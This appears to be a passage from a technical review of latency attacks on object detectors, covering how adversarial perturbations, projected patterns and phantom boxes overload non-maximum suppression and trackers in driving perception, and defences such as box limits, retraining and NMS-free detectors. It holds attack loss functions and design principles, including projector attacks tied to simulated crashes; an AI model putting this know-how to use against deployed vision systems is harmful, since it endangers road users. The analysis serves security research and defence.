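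where $N$, $\alpha$ and $T_{\text{base}}$ depend mainly on the hardware. Below $N$, extra boxes cost almost nothing, and above it, doubling the boxes should quadruple the time. The Groundswell measurements fit this roughly. Between 13,000 and 19,000 boxes, the number of pairs doubles and the NMS time rises from 11.6 to 30.7 milliseconds.

### Daedalus makes boxes too small to overlap

Wang, Li and colleagues (2019) designed *Daedalus*, the first attack on NMS, to flood the output with false detections, and they did not measure delay. They observed that boxes escape deletion if they are too small to overlap.

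The two boxes from the first section are each 100 by 100 pixels, with centres 20 pixels apart and an IoU of 0.67. If both shrink to 30 by 30 pixels around the same centres, they share 300 square pixels and together cover 1,500. Their IoU falls to 0.2, so NMS with a limit of 0.45 keeps both. At 20 by 20 pixels, they no longer overlap.

Wang and colleagues compared three losses. One lowers the IoU of every pair directly, and another shrinks the boxes and also pushes their centres apart. They chose the third, which only shrinks the boxes and raises their scores:

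$$f_3 = \mathbb{E}_i\left[(s_i - 1)^2 + \left(\frac{w_i h_i}{WH}\right)^2\right]$$

Here $s_i$ is the score of box $i$, $w_i$ and $h_i$ are its width and height, and $W$ and $H$ are those of the image. The average runs over the boxes of the class under attack. This loss avoids computing millions of overlaps at every optimisation step, and it worked best. With success defined as a fall in the loss of at least 70%, it succeeded on seven of ten test images, compared with four and two for the other two losses.

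The digital version of Daedalus makes a separate faint change to each entire image, which took about 22 minutes per image to compute. The attack raised the number of boxes YOLOv3 reported on 100 COCO images from 812 to 286,469, or nearly 2,900 per image. Up to 99.9% of the detections were false positives, and mAP fell to zero for all but the weakest versions of the attack.

Daedalus also exists as a printed poster, which is an adversarial patch in the proper sense. Wang and colleagues filmed an indoor scene and optimised the poster over the video frames, applying the usual random transformations and penalising unprintable colours. The largest of three posters worked at distances from 0.2 to 1.8 metres and at up to 19.5 degrees to either side. The smallest worked only up to 1.2 metres. The paper doesn't report how many boxes the posters produced, so it is unclear whether they could have caused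 a noticeable delay.

### One perturbation for every frame

A change that takes 22 minutes to compute is useless against live video. Shapira, Zolfi and colleagues (2022), in *Phantom Sponges*, instead made a faint universal perturbation of the whole image, which works on every frame. They were also the first to make delay the aim of an attack on a detector. Their loss has three terms:

$$\min_P\; \mathbb{E}_x\big[\lambda_1 \ell_{\text{count}} + \lambda_2 \ell_{\text{area}} + \lambda_3 \ell_{\text{keep}}\big]$$

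The first term raises the number of boxes that pass the threshold $T$. If $C'$ is the set of all candidates in the altered image, it is

$$\ell_{\text{count}} = \frac{1}{|C'|}\sum_{i:\, s_i \le T} (T - s_i)$$

With a threshold of 0.25, a box scoring 0.05 adds 0.20 to the sum and one scoring 0.24 adds 0.01. A box above the threshold adds nothing, so the optimisation does not push its score higher.

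The second term is the average area of the boxes that pass, as in Daedalus. The third term is meant to keep the attack from being noticed. For each object that the detector finds in the clean image, it adds 1 minus the IoU between that object's box and the best-fitting box in the altered image. The term is zero if every original detection is still there in the same place.

The attack aims at a single class, usually "car", because this makes NMS compare far more pairs of boxes when it runs separately for each class. If 19,000 boxes are spread evenly over COCO's 80 classes, each run handles about 240 boxes, and all the runs together compare only 2.2 million pairs. Putting every box in one class brings the number back to 180 million. Another common version of NMS processes all classes in one run, after adding a different offset to the coordinates of each class so that boxes of different classes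 never overlap. For that version, the choice of class made little difference.

The worst-case number of comparisons in NMS is quadratic in the number of boxes, $n$. Shapira and colleagues call it factorial, which contradicts their own description, and a follow-up paper repeats the error. In the worst case, no boxes overlap, so each round removes only the box it has just examined. The rounds take $n-1$, $n-2$, and so on down to 1 comparisons, which add up to $n(n-1)/2$. For 20 boxes that is 190 comparisons, while 20 factorial is more than two billion billion.

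They optimised the pattern on 1,500 driving images and tested it on 500 others with YOLOv5s. With the third term switched off, 19,200 boxes entered NMS, and NMS time rose from 2.2 to 37.1 milliseconds. In a separate test on 15 driving videos, the same setting raised the total time per frame from 24.7 to 62.2 milliseconds, which lowered the rate from about 40 frames per second to 16. The paper reports the rise in time per frame as 251%, but the new time is about 2.5 times the original, an increase of about 152%.

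### Do the surviving boxes matter?

Daedalus and Phantom Sponges both shrink boxes so that more of them survive NMS. Chen and colleagues argue in *Overload* that this is wasted effort if the aim is delay. NMS on a GPU computes all the overlaps before it deletes anything, so a box costs nearly as much time if NMS deletes it as if NMS keeps it. They model the time as

$$T = s\,(n^2 + nb)$$

where $b$ is the number of surviving boxes and $s$ here is a constant for the hardware. If hardly any boxes survive, the time is about $sn^2$. If all of them do, it is $2sn^2$, only twice as long. In tests with artificial boxes, raising the number of candidates increased the time up to 20-fold, while raising the number of survivors roughly doubled it.

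They checked this on attacked images by changing the IoU limit of NMS. With a limit of 0, any overlap is enough to delete a box, and the median image took 200 milliseconds, with 550 boxes surviving. With a limit of 1, NMS deletes no boxes, and the median image took 245 milliseconds, with all 24,381 surviving. The median images in the two tests were different, and the second had 18% more candidates, which by the formula would account for the whole difference in time.

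The candidate count does not fully explain the running time, though. In the main test, one image with 23,112 candidates took 122 milliseconds and another with 24,859 took 294. By the formula, the second should have taken roughly 16% longer. The paper mentions scheduling and memory caching as outside influences on running time, but does not identify the cause of this difference.

The Overload attack therefore drops the terms for area and overlap and only raises confidence:

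$$\max_x \sum_i \log(c_i)$$

where $c_i$ is the confidence of box $i$. The logarithm matters because its slope is $1/c$. A box with a confidence of 0.05 gets a push of 20 and one with 0.9 a push of 1.1, so the effort goes to boxes that are still below the threshold. The function $-\log(1-c)$ also rewards confidence, but it gives the same two boxes pushes of about 1 and 10. It produced 10,955 candidates for the median image, while the logarithm produced 22,273.

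A second idea is to vary the attack's step size across the image. The method divides the image into a grid, typically 5 by 5, and counts the boxes in each cell. It then takes smaller steps in cells that are already full or where the attack makes no progress, and larger steps elsewhere. On YOLOv5s, this raised the median only from 22,273 to 24,000 candidates, close to the maximum of 25,200. The gain was larger on the smaller YOLOv5n, where the median rose from 16,755 to 22,363.

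Like the digital Daedalus attack, Overload computes a separate change to the whole of each image, but it runs much faster. It processed 16 images in about three minutes, while Daedalus took about 145 minutes for ten.

The reported tenfold slowdown comes from the Jetson NX, a small computer for robots and cameras. In a simulated pipeline of 1,000 images, the average time per image rose from 23 to 230 milliseconds. When only a quarter of the images were adversarial, the average was 81 milliseconds. On an A100, a GPU for data centres, the time rose about 3.4-fold, from 16 to 54 milliseconds.

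### More delay, fewer true detections

A detector that reports thousands of cars and misses the real ones is easy to recognise as faulty. An attacker who wants the delay to go unnoticed has to keep the original detections, which limits the number of phantoms.

Phantom boxes do not remove the real ones through NMS. A 10 by 10 pixel phantom inside a car's 100 by 60 pixel box has an IoU of less than 0.02 with it, far too low for NMS to delete either box. Real detections are more likely to disappear because the perturbation on and around the car also changes the features the network uses to compute the car's score and box.

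Phantom Sponges uses two weights that add up to 1, $\lambda_1$ for increasing the number of boxes and $\lambda_3$ for preserving the original detections. With all the weight on the number of boxes, the detector still found 18% of the objects it had found in the clean images. In the setting that Shapira and colleagues consider the best compromise, it found 77%, but only 9,000 boxes entered NMS, which took 13 milliseconds. The total time per image rose by 45%. They describe detection in this setting as uncompromised, although the detector missed nearly a quarter of the objects.

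In these compromise settings, the optimisation put the phantoms near the edges of the image, because most vehicles in driving images appear in the centre. On the VOC photographs, where objects can be anywhere, a similar compromise that kept 72% of objects allowed only 3,000 boxes.

*Beyond PhantomSponges* (Schoof, Koffas and colleagues, 2024) replaced the area term with the average IoU over all pairs of boxes. Computing this average needs so much memory that the software went back to the area term whenever memory ran out. It is unclear how often that happened. The attack is again a universal perturbation of the whole image.

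Their headline result is a 550% increase in NMS time on YOLOv5s, from 0.8 to 5.2 milliseconds. Total time rose by about half, from 9.5 to 14.2 milliseconds. They also call the new attack up to 550% more effective than the original, but that comparison uses a setting in which the original added no boxes. In another setting, the original raised NMS time to 7.5 milliseconds, although the detector then kept only 40% of its detections instead of 54%. It is fairer to compare settings that keep the same share of detections. At 54%, total time was 11.4 milliseconds with the original attack and 14.2 with the new one, so the new loss does seem to help.

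Groundswell sets the balance more simply. Its loss has only the terms for the number and area of boxes, and a mask restricts the perturbation to bands at the top and bottom of the image. Xia and colleagues found that in a large set of driving images, the middle 30% of the image's height contains over 71% of the objects. The attacker chooses what share of objects the clear middle band should contain. During optimisation, the software widens this band if it contains too few and narrows it if it contains too many. For a target of 80%, the band settled at about 40% of the image.

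The table shows their results for Groundswell and Phantom Sponges on YOLOv5s. Times are in milliseconds, and the last column is the share of the original detections that remained.

| Attack and setting | Boxes entering NMS | NMS time | Total time | Detections kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 101 | 1.7 | 15.2 | 100% |
| Groundswell, target 0% | 19,000 | 30.7 | 41.4 | 18.1% |
| Groundswell, target 40% | 17,300 | 23.8 | 38.4 | 38.2% |
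| Groundswell, target 80% | 13,000 | 11.6 | 24.0 | 64.3% |
| Phantom Sponges, $\lambda_3 = 0$ | 18,900 | 26.2 | 39.8 | 18% |
| Phantom Sponges, $\lambda_3 = 0.2$ | 15,500 | 16.9 | 29.3 | 45.6% |
| Phantom Sponges, $\lambda_3 = 0.3$ | 13,300 | 12.8 | 24.9 | 62.9% |

An attack that keeps about two thirds of the detections loses most of the delay, with the total falling from about 41 to 24 milliseconds. The two attacks are nearly equal at both ends of the range. The 0.9 millisecond gap between their stealthiest settings is too small to be meaningful, because the time outside NMS, which should be constant, varies from 10.7 to 14.6 milliseconds in the same table. Groundswell's advantage is that it makes the pattern faster. Each pass through the training images took about 50 seconds instead of 250, because the method never has to match phantom boxes with the original detections.

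The attack slows newer detectors less. Groundswell's strongest setting raised the total time from 12.8 to 18.2 milliseconds on YOLOv8s and from 15.3 to 20.9 on YOLOv11s. Only 6,400 and 7,500 boxes, respectively, entered NMS, as expected, since these networks produce far fewer candidates. NMS-free detectors skip this step.

### Ghost objects without access to the model

All of these attacks need the detector's gradients, and they transfer poorly to other detectors. A perturbation that Shapira and colleagues made on YOLOv5s produced an average of only 10 candidates on YOLOv3 and 5 on YOLOv4, and NMS took no longer than usual. Both detectors also lost at least 90% of their original detections, so the perturbation hid objects instead of slowing the detectors down. A perturbation made on all three versions put between 11,800 and 14,500 boxes into NMS on each of them, but this helps only if the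 attacker has guessed the right set of models. Chen and colleagues found no transfer even between different sizes of YOLOv5, and an independent re-test later confirmed that the known attacks are model-specific.

A black-box attacker has a further problem. The detector's final list leaves out every box below the threshold, so it gives no sign that a phantom with a score of 0.2 is close to succeeding. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Steal Now and Attack Later*, the team behind Overload, avoid this by starting with objects that a detector already recognises:

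1. They run any available detector on about 500 public images and store the objects it finds.
2. They divide the target image into a grid, paste stored objects into cells with few detections, and send the result to the target detector.
3. They reduce the changes step by step until no pixel differs from the original by more than a set limit. If a cell loses its phantom on the way, they paste in new objects.

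The attack changes grid cells all over the image, so it is again not a patch. With a limit of 32, presumably in brightness levels out of 255, it succeeded on 81% to 83% of images with YOLOv8, 35% or 36% with Faster R-CNN, and 15% to 18% with Google's commercial image-recognition service. With a limit of 8, it succeeded on at most 9% of images with any of them. The attack never worked on Microsoft's Azure service, which discards objects smaller than 5% of the image.

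An attack counts as a success here if it adds more than 20 objects to the output. These successes show that an attacker can create phantoms without knowing the model. Chen and colleagues did not measure any delay, however. They assume that running time is proportional to the number of objects, but by their own analysis in *Overload*, 20 more boxes in NMS would add negligible time compared with the fixed overhead.

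### Only the poster is a patch

The word "patch" appears often in writing about these attacks, but most of them alter the image after the camera has taken it.

| Attack | What it changes | Same pattern for every image? | Delay measured? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daedalus, digital | Whole image, faintly | No | No |
| Daedalus, poster | A printed patch in the scene | Yes | No |
| Phantom Sponges | Whole image, faintly | Yes | Yes |
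| Beyond PhantomSponges | Whole image, faintly | Yes | Yes |
| Overload | Whole image, faintly | No | Yes |
| Groundswell | Top and bottom bands, faintly | Yes | Yes |
| Steal Now and Attack Later | Grid cells across the whole image | No | No |

None of these experiments measured a delay caused by a printed patch, but a small one would probably cause very little. A patch of 100 by 100 pixels covers 2.4% of an image of 640 by 640 pixels. YOLOv5 spreads its candidates evenly over the image, so about 615 of the 25,200 have their centres on the patch. Those candidates form about 189,000 pairs, roughly a thousandth of the number in Groundswell's strongest setting. On the Jetson, even the Overload image with 4,098 candidates took only 18.7 milliseconds, compared with 16.4 for a typical clean image.

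A patch can also raise the scores of boxes beyond its edges, but its influence weakens with distance. If it could control only the boxes centred on it, it would have to cover three quarters of the image to send 19,000 boxes to NMS. A poster covers that much only when it is very close to the camera, but a transparent sticker on the lens could cover the whole view.

Xia and colleagues propose using such a sticker or a projector for Groundswell, but they tested the pattern only digitally. It may be sensitive to light, because when they darkened the images by a fifth of the full brightness range, the number of boxes entering NMS fell from 15,505 to 6,132. A pattern optimised over random brightness changes still produced 9,555 boxes in the darkened images.

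## Do the slowdowns survive on real hardware and with default settings?

The researchers who built the latency attacks timed them on detectors, graphics processors and settings they chose themselves. Monteuuis and colleagues (2025), in *Latency NMS Attacks*, tried four of the attacks under other conditions and concluded that in their current form they are "just fantasy". But two other groups measured long delays when they projected patterns onto walls and cars. Muller, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Physical Latency Attacks against Camera-based Perception*, measured up to 8.1 seconds with an attack called DetStorm, and Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *SlowPerception*, measured 2.5 seconds on average. Nearly all of the delay in SlowPerception came from the tracker and not from NMS, so these results conflict less than they seem to.

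### A second test of four attacks

Monteuuis and colleagues applied their test framework, EVADE, to four attacks with public code: Daedalus, Phantom Sponges, Overload and Beyond PhantomSponges. According to *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* by Gu and colleagues, the tests covered 15 YOLO models, seven hardware platforms, three datasets and three defences. Monteuuis's team also converted the detectors to three deployment file formats, tried versions with weights rounded to 8-bit integers, and generated 114 sets of attacked images in total.

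The attacks did not transfer to other YOLO versions, or even to other sizes of the same version, so an attacker has to know the exact model. The universal patterns of Phantom Sponges and its successor also failed on images from a new dataset, even when both datasets showed driving scenes. That makes them much less useful, because an attacker would want to make the pattern before seeing images from the victim's camera. Changing the file format did not stop the attacks, and Overload also worked on the 8-bit versions.

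Each of the three defences removed the effect of all four attacks on the number of boxes the detector reported. However, the number of boxes does not measure processing time, and how the two differ depends on where each setting acts.

### The order in which the limits apply

Ultralytics, the company behind YOLOv5 and YOLOv8, supplies software that handles the candidate boxes in this order:

1. It discards every candidate below the confidence threshold.
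2. It sorts the rest by score and keeps at most 30,000.
3. It runs NMS on all of these.
4. It keeps at most 300 of the boxes that survive NMS, unless the user changes this limit.

Suppose 19,000 phantom boxes pass the threshold, as in Groundswell's strongest setting. Step 2 removes none of them, so NMS has about 180 million pairs to compare. If every box survives NMS, step 4 discards 18,700 of them, but NMS has already finished by then. Lowering step 4's limit from 300 to 10 would shorten the list without making NMS faster.

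Monteuuis and colleagues tested this change as a defence. Under the four attacks, the number of reported boxes fell from 152–300 to 6–8, close to the 5 that remained for clean images. Gu and colleagues object that a limit of 10 keeps the count at or below 10 whatever happens inside NMS. The limit does protect later software such as a tracker, which then receives at most 10 boxes per frame. The original tests of the four attacks set the limit to 30,000, which Monteuuis and colleagues consider unrealistic for most applications.

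Only a limit on the boxes entering NMS reduces its work. Monteuuis and colleagues put this limit at 25,000 for YOLOv5 and 8,000 for YOLOv8, roughly the number of candidates each network outputs for an image of 640 by 640 pixels. The software's own limit of 30,000 therefore has no effect at this size. At 1280 by 1280 pixels, YOLOv5 would output 100,800 candidates and YOLOv8 33,600. The software would cut both to 30,000 in the worst case, so YOLOv8 would lose its advantage.

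A higher confidence threshold would also keep boxes out of NMS. The losses in DetStorm and Phantom Sponges stop rewarding a box once its score passes the threshold the attacker expects, typically 0.25, so many phantoms may score only slightly above it. But a higher threshold would discard real objects too. In Muller and colleagues' tests, a threshold of 0.4 lost 33% of the real detections and 0.5 lost 71%. The attacker can also optimise the pattern for a higher threshold.

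### A calculation instead of a timing

Monteuuis and colleagues timed NMS on each of the seven platforms using artificial sets of boxes of increasing size, rather than timing each attack on each platform. From the resulting curves, they read off how many boxes would use up a time budget of 100 to 500 milliseconds, a range meant to cover different applications. When NMS ran on a GPU, this number was always higher than the number of boxes the detector can pass on.

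An advantage of this method is that it doesn't depend on how good any one attack is. If the curves are right, even a perfect attack on NMS could not exceed the budget with those models and settings. But when NMS ran on an ordinary processor (CPU), YOLOv5 could pass on enough boxes to delay the output by 2 seconds. YOLOv8 could pass on fewer, so the delay stayed under 500 milliseconds.

The conclusion is harder to accept at the lower end of the range. Chen and colleagues measured an average of 230 milliseconds per image for Overload on a Jetson NX, which is well over 100 milliseconds but under 500.

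Whether a slowdown counts as a successful attack also depends on the time budget. A car at 50 km/h travels 1.4 metres in 100 milliseconds and 6.9 metres in 500. Xia and colleagues used a budget of 30 milliseconds for automated driving, so they counted Groundswell's total of 41.4 milliseconds as a success. By the standard of Monteuuis and colleagues, the same delay is harmless. Gu and colleagues point out that no single deadline applies to all automated vehicles, because the acceptable delay depends on speed, braking distance and the rest of the system's design.

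### DetStorm

DetStorm needs a projector, a camera and full knowledge of the victim's detector. The attacker first makes a universal pattern for each of 119 kinds of surface. During the attack, a neural network divides the attacker's camera image into zones such as road, wall and car. The software cuts the patterns to fit these zones, joins them into one picture and projects it onto the scene, updating it about 29 times per second on a laptop.

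Muller and colleagues attacked YOLOv5s with a confidence threshold of 0.25, NMS on the GPU, a common tracker called SORT and otherwise default settings. The reported 506% increase in detected objects, to about six times as many as before, comes from a simulation in which they digitally added the patterns to 1,000 driving images, only on surfaces that a projector could reach. The figure is slightly uncertain because a score of 0 means no change under the paper's formula, but a score of 1 means no change in two places in the text. If the text is right, the increase is 406%.

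Adding more objects did not reliably increase the delay. Under the same restrictions, Phantom Sponges increased the number of objects by 487%, almost as much as DetStorm. But its longest delay on an RTX 2080 Ti desktop GPU was 0.44 seconds, compared with 1.52 seconds for DetStorm.

In the physical tests, the team ran 34 projector attacks in residential and commercial areas, 15 of them in daytime. A camera on a research vehicle recorded the scenes, and the team later replayed the recordings on five GPUs while the vehicle was stationary. The times below are in seconds, and the no-attack times come from ordinary driving images taken elsewhere.

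| GPU | No attack | Average under attack | Longest under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jetson Nano | 0.13 | 7.17 | 8.1 |
| Jetson TX2 | 0.11 | 3.2 | 6.05 |
| RTX 2080 Ti | 0.062 | 1.79 | 3 |
| RTX 3070 | 0.035 | 0.175 | 0.6 |
| RTX 3080 | 0.013 | 0.175 | 0.56 |

The 8.1-second delay is the longest on the slowest device. Muller and colleagues treat any delay over 0.1 seconds as unsafe for a self-driving car, and both Jetson boards exceed that limit even without an attack. The RTX 2080 Ti is more relevant because it was the GPU in the research vehicle.

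The team also simulated a car running Autoware, an open-source self-driving system, as it approached a stalled vehicle. Once the delay reached 0.27 seconds, the camera software always failed to respond in time. In clear weather, a laser-based distance sensor detected the obstacle late and the car braked dangerously hard, but in rain the sensor failed and the car crashed. The average delays on the two fastest GPUs were shorter than 0.27 seconds, although the longest were about twice that.

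DetStorm has to cover much more of the view than a patch normally does. It produced only 20% of its maximum number of phantoms when 82% of the view was usable for projection, and 50% when 97% was usable. Muller and colleagues estimate that at least half of the surroundings must be suitable for projection before the delay becomes significant, which might be true of a street with buildings on both sides but would not be true of open country.

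### Where DetStorm and EVADE disagree

Monteuuis and colleagues did not test DetStorm because, they said, it had no public code, although the DetStorm paper links to a code repository. They argue that DetStorm shares the weaknesses of Phantom Sponges, but this is an inference. Monteuuis is also one of DetStorm's authors.

The two studies agree about how well the attack transfers between detectors. Patterns made on YOLOv5s caused no delay on YOLOv3, YOLOv4 or other sizes of YOLOv5. In 63% of cases they made the other detector miss real objects instead.

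Muller and colleagues disagree with Monteuuis and colleagues about how long NMS takes. Across all their experiments, Muller's group attributes 41% of the total time to NMS, 42% to the tracker and 17% to the detector's network. If the share was similar on the RTX 2080 Ti, NMS alone took about 0.7 seconds there, much longer than Monteuuis's group considers possible on a GPU.

The number of boxes doesn't seem to explain this. When Muller and colleagues varied the limit on boxes entering NMS, the delay stayed about the same for limits between 5,000 and 20,000. If NMS had been processing 20,000 boxes, a limit of 5,000 would have reduced the number of pairs to compare 16-fold, so most attacked images probably produced no more than a few thousand boxes. Xia and colleagues measured only 31 milliseconds for 19,000 boxes on a desktop GPU. Something other than the number of comparisons must have slowed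 DetStorm's NMS, and finding out what would require timing its steps separately.

The delay fell quickly on all five GPUs when the limit was set below about 3,000 boxes. A detector that looks only for traffic lights could use such a low limit. But Muller and colleagues warn that the software keeps the highest-scoring boxes, so an attacker who creates 3,000 phantoms that all outscore the real traffic light would push it off the list, turning the latency attack into a hiding attack.

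### SlowPerception delays the tracker

Ma and colleagues also used a projector, which costs about $500, and tested it in two parking-lot scenes, a U-turn and a left turn. They attacked YOLOv5 paired with one of three trackers, all in their default configurations. They timed how long the recordings took to process on three desktop or server machines, with a Titan V, an RTX 2080 Ti and an RTX 3090.

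The attack projects a sequence of patterns that produce phantom boxes of different shapes, so the tracker keeps opening new tracks and has to maintain nearly 2,000. The delay depended strongly on the tracker. Averaged over the scenes and machines, the total time per frame was 0.9 seconds with OC-SORT, 1.5 with SORT and 4.7 with BoostTrack+, which also runs a network to describe the appearance of every box. The mean of these is 2.4 seconds, slightly less than the 2.5 in the paper.

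NMS took 1 to 3 milliseconds in these physical tests, about as long as it does without an attack. Ma and colleagues attribute 99% of the delay to the tracker. Their experiment therefore supports the view that NMS on a GPU is hard to slow down, even though the whole system became dangerously slow. The tracker's share of the delay also explains why their attack did better than earlier ones. When they adapted Phantom Sponges to the same projector, the total time was only about 0.25 seconds.

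Patterns made using one detector again did not slow the others. In digital tests, patterns made using YOLOv5 left the total time at 0.02 seconds on YOLOv3 and 0.03 seconds on YOLOv4. Patterns made using all three detectors together delayed each of them by at least 3 seconds.

The 97% collision rate that Gu and colleagues list for SlowPerception counts running a stop sign as well as crashing. In one simulation, a car running Baidu Apollo crashed in 28 of 30 runs (93%) when another vehicle moved into the lane ahead of it. In the other, a car with different software ran a stop sign in all 30 runs. Each test had ten runs at each of three speeds, from 25 to 35 miles per hour.

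Ma and colleagues simulated the attack by adding a fixed delay to the cars' software, rather than using the projected patterns. The delay equalled the average they had measured with OC-SORT, the fastest of the three trackers. The result shows how a car behaves when its camera software is almost a second late. Whether a projector can keep up that delay while following a car at 35 miles per hour remains untested, since the physical tests took place in parking lots.

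### Retraining the detector for a given GPU

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Can't Slow me Down*, timed attacks on several kinds of hardware and set a much tighter deadline than Monteuuis and colleagues did. A camera that delivers 30 frames per second (FPS) leaves 33 milliseconds to process each frame. Phantom Sponges and Overload pushed the total time per frame past this limit even on an A100.

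They found that the bottleneck differs between devices. On Jetson boards, which have few processing cores, most of the added time goes to computing overlaps. Desktop GPUs do this quickly but then spend most of the time moving data about the boxes between the GPU and the CPU. In simplified notation, the deadline is met if

$$a n^2 + b n < T - T_{\text{net}}$$

where $n$ is the number of boxes entering NMS, $a$ and $b$ are constants for the speed of computing overlaps and moving data, $T$ is the time available per frame and $T_{\text{net}}$ is the time the network needs. Solving for $n$ gives the largest number of boxes that the device can handle:

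$$n_{\max} = \frac{\sqrt{b^2 + 4a\,(T - T_{\text{net}})} - b}{2a}$$

The solution printed in the paper has a minus sign under the root and lacks the final $-b$. With that formula, a longer deadline would allow fewer boxes.

The defence retrains the detector on attacked images with the correct labels, a method called adversarial training. Wang and colleagues noticed that attacks create phantoms in the background first, because turning empty road into a false object takes a smaller change than adding a false object on top of a real one. They therefore place a mask over each real object and train mainly on faint changes to the background. They shrink the masks in stages, exposing more of the image to the changes, until the attacked images produce fewer than $n_{\max}$ boxes on average.

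On a Jetson Orin NX, the defense raised the frame rate under attack from 13 to 43 FPS, which cut the time per image from about 77 to 23 milliseconds. The undefended detector misses the 33-millisecond deadline, but its 77 milliseconds would still fit within the shortest budget that Monteuuis and colleagues considered.

The retrained detector is less accurate on clean images. The table gives the mAP of YOLOv5s at an IoU of 0.5. BDD is a dataset of driving scenes.

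| Dataset | Clean, ordinary | Clean, retrained | Overload, ordinary | Overload, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC | 73.3 | 68.9 | 4.5 | 53.3 |
| COCO | 51.3 | 43.6 | 7.9 | 36.7 |
| BDD | 50.7 | 34.6 | 4.7 | 26.5 |

Wang and colleagues emphasise that retraining lowered the detector's accuracy by only 4.4 points on VOC, the dataset on which they also measured execution times. On driving scenes, the retrained detector lost 16.1 points, almost a third of its accuracy, and it would be less accurate on every drive, even without an attack. Muller and colleagues expect that an attacker could get around such retraining by making new patterns for the retrained detector, but they give no measurements for this.

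## Do detectors without non-maximum suppression remove the problem?

Removing NMS protects a detector's speed more directly than retraining does. YOLOv10, YOLO26 and RT-DETR all work without NMS, so their running time doesn't depend on how many objects they detect. In video, however, a tracker then processes the boxes, and it takes longer when there are more of them.

### A fixed amount of work per image

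Most YOLO detectors learn to detect each object from many positions at once, which is why they produce duplicates. To avoid this in YOLOv10, Wang and colleagues train two output branches on the same features. One learns from many boxes per object, which gives the network more examples. The other learns from a single box per object, the one with the highest value of

$$m = s \cdot p^{\alpha} \cdot \text{IoU}^{\beta}$$

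where $p$ is the box's score for the right class, the IoU is with the real object's box, and $s$ depends on whether the box's grid position lies inside the object. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 6$, a box with a score of 0.6 and an IoU of 0.9 gets 0.41. It beats a box with a score of 0.9 and an IoU of 0.8, which gets 0.25. After training, YOLOv10 discards the branch that learned from many boxes and keeps the other.

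For a given image size, the network always computes the same number of boxes and selects those with the highest scores, so an empty street takes as much computation as a crowded one. *DETRs Beat YOLOs on Real-time Object Detection* (Zhao, Lv and colleagues, 2023) introduced RT-DETR, a faster relative of DETR. RT-DETR selects a fixed number of positions from its feature map, usually 300, and a transformer turns each position into one box with class scores. On an empty street, it still computes 300 boxes, but most score too low to count as detections.

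Zhao and colleagues also measured how NMS time varies without any attack. When they lowered YOLOv8's confidence threshold from 0.05 to 0.001, more boxes entered NMS, and the time for its main step rose from 1.06 to 2.36 milliseconds. Because NMS time varies, *GTR* (2026), which compares the speed of many detectors, averages over 5,000 images for detectors with NMS but only 1,000 for those without it.

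YOLO26 can lose this protection when a user exports it. Some software for running exported models doesn't support the selection of the top 300 boxes. According to Jocher and colleagues, the export then switches automatically to the optional dense output, which brings back NMS and the attacks on it.

### The tracker's table of costs

In every frame, a tracker matches the predicted positions of its tracks to the new detections. According to Adžemović (2025) in *Deep Learning-Based Multi-Object Tracking*, SORT does this by building a table with one row per track and one column per detection. Each cell holds a score for that pair, such as the negative of their IoU, so a larger overlap gives a lower score. SORT then finds the one-to-one matches with the lowest total score and rejects pairs that overlap too little.

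For $M$ tracks and $N$ detections, the table has $M \times N$ cells. According to *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses*, the number of steps needed to find the best matches can grow with the cube of the larger of $M$ and $N$.

SORT's original setting deletes an unmatched track after one missed frame, while *ByteTrack* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2021) keeps it for 30. ByteTrack also runs a second round of matching between leftover tracks and low-scoring boxes, because a low score can mean the object is partly hidden.

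### Five boxes per frame, twenty tracks

A cap on detections limits the number of columns in the table, but the number of rows can still grow. *TrackShield* (Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with a detector that passes on at most five boxes per frame and a tracker that keeps unmatched tracks for four frames. The table below shows one way to attack this setup, assuming that a single detection starts a track. The attacker places five phantoms in a different part of the image in each frame, then returns to the first part before its tracks expire.

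| Frame | Where the five phantoms appear | Tracks before matching | Pairs to compare | Tracks afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Region A | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| 2 | Region B | 5 | 25 | 10 |
| 3 | Region C | 10 | 50 | 15 |
| 4 | Region D | 15 | 75 | 20 |
| 5 | Region A again | 20 | 100 | 20 |

Two real pedestrians would need only 2 × 2 = 4 comparisons per frame, so the attack increases the work 25-fold without exceeding the detection cap. With a cap of 500 detections and tracks that last 30 frames, the same calculation gives 15,000 tracks and 7.5 million pairs to compare.

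### SlowTrack keeps false tracks alive

*SlowTrack* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2023) uses this principle to attack detectors with and without NMS. The attack divides the image into regions and schedules when phantoms should appear in each. Phantoms must stay in a region for enough consecutive frames to start tracks, then reappear there before the tracker deletes those tracks.

The attack adds faint noise to every video frame, chosen to lower a weighted sum of three losses. The first loss raises the scores of boxes in the chosen region. The second shrinks the boxes, as in Daedalus, and applies only to detectors that use NMS. The third makes new phantoms similar enough to the lost tracks for the tracker to match them to those tracks. The attacker needs full access to the detector but doesn't need to know the tracker's exact settings.

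Ma and colleagues tested SlowTrack on four combinations of detector and tracker, using two video datasets and three GPUs. They report that the attack added an average of 28.4 times the normal processing time to the whole camera pipeline, so a frame took over 29 times as long. They call this 2.9 times the effect of earlier attacks, but their published results average 17.4 for Overload and 8.6 for Phantom Sponges. That makes SlowTrack's effect 1.6 times Overload's and 3.3 times that of Phantom Sponges.

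In simulated driving with Baidu Apollo, SlowTrack's delays led to crashes in 95% of 80 runs, compared with 20% for Phantom Sponges and 41% for Overload, two earlier attacks. The runs covered a vehicle changing lanes and a junction with a stop sign. As in the later SlowPerception study, the researchers simulated only the delay, not the altered images.

The paper also includes a preliminary test of a digital patch. With YOLOv5 and SORT, the patch added 82.3 times the normal processing time, while the faint noise added 50.9 times. Ma and colleagues attribute the difference to the patch's greater strength, which gives them better control over where phantoms appear. They don't report the patch's size or position, so readers can't tell whether it would fit on a real object. The best physical evidence for tracker overload still comes from Ma and colleagues' SlowPerception projector tests.

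### A later test on a Jetson board

Gu and colleagues reran the SlowTrack attack on a Jetson AGX Orin, using ByteTrack with a detector that passed it at most 500 boxes per frame. In a video of pedestrians, the average number of tracks rose from 20.5 to 1,677.7, and tracking time rose from 3.27 to 139.90 milliseconds per frame. Tracking took 43 times as long, but the whole pipeline took only about 4.5 times as long, because the detector normally takes up most of the processing time on this board.

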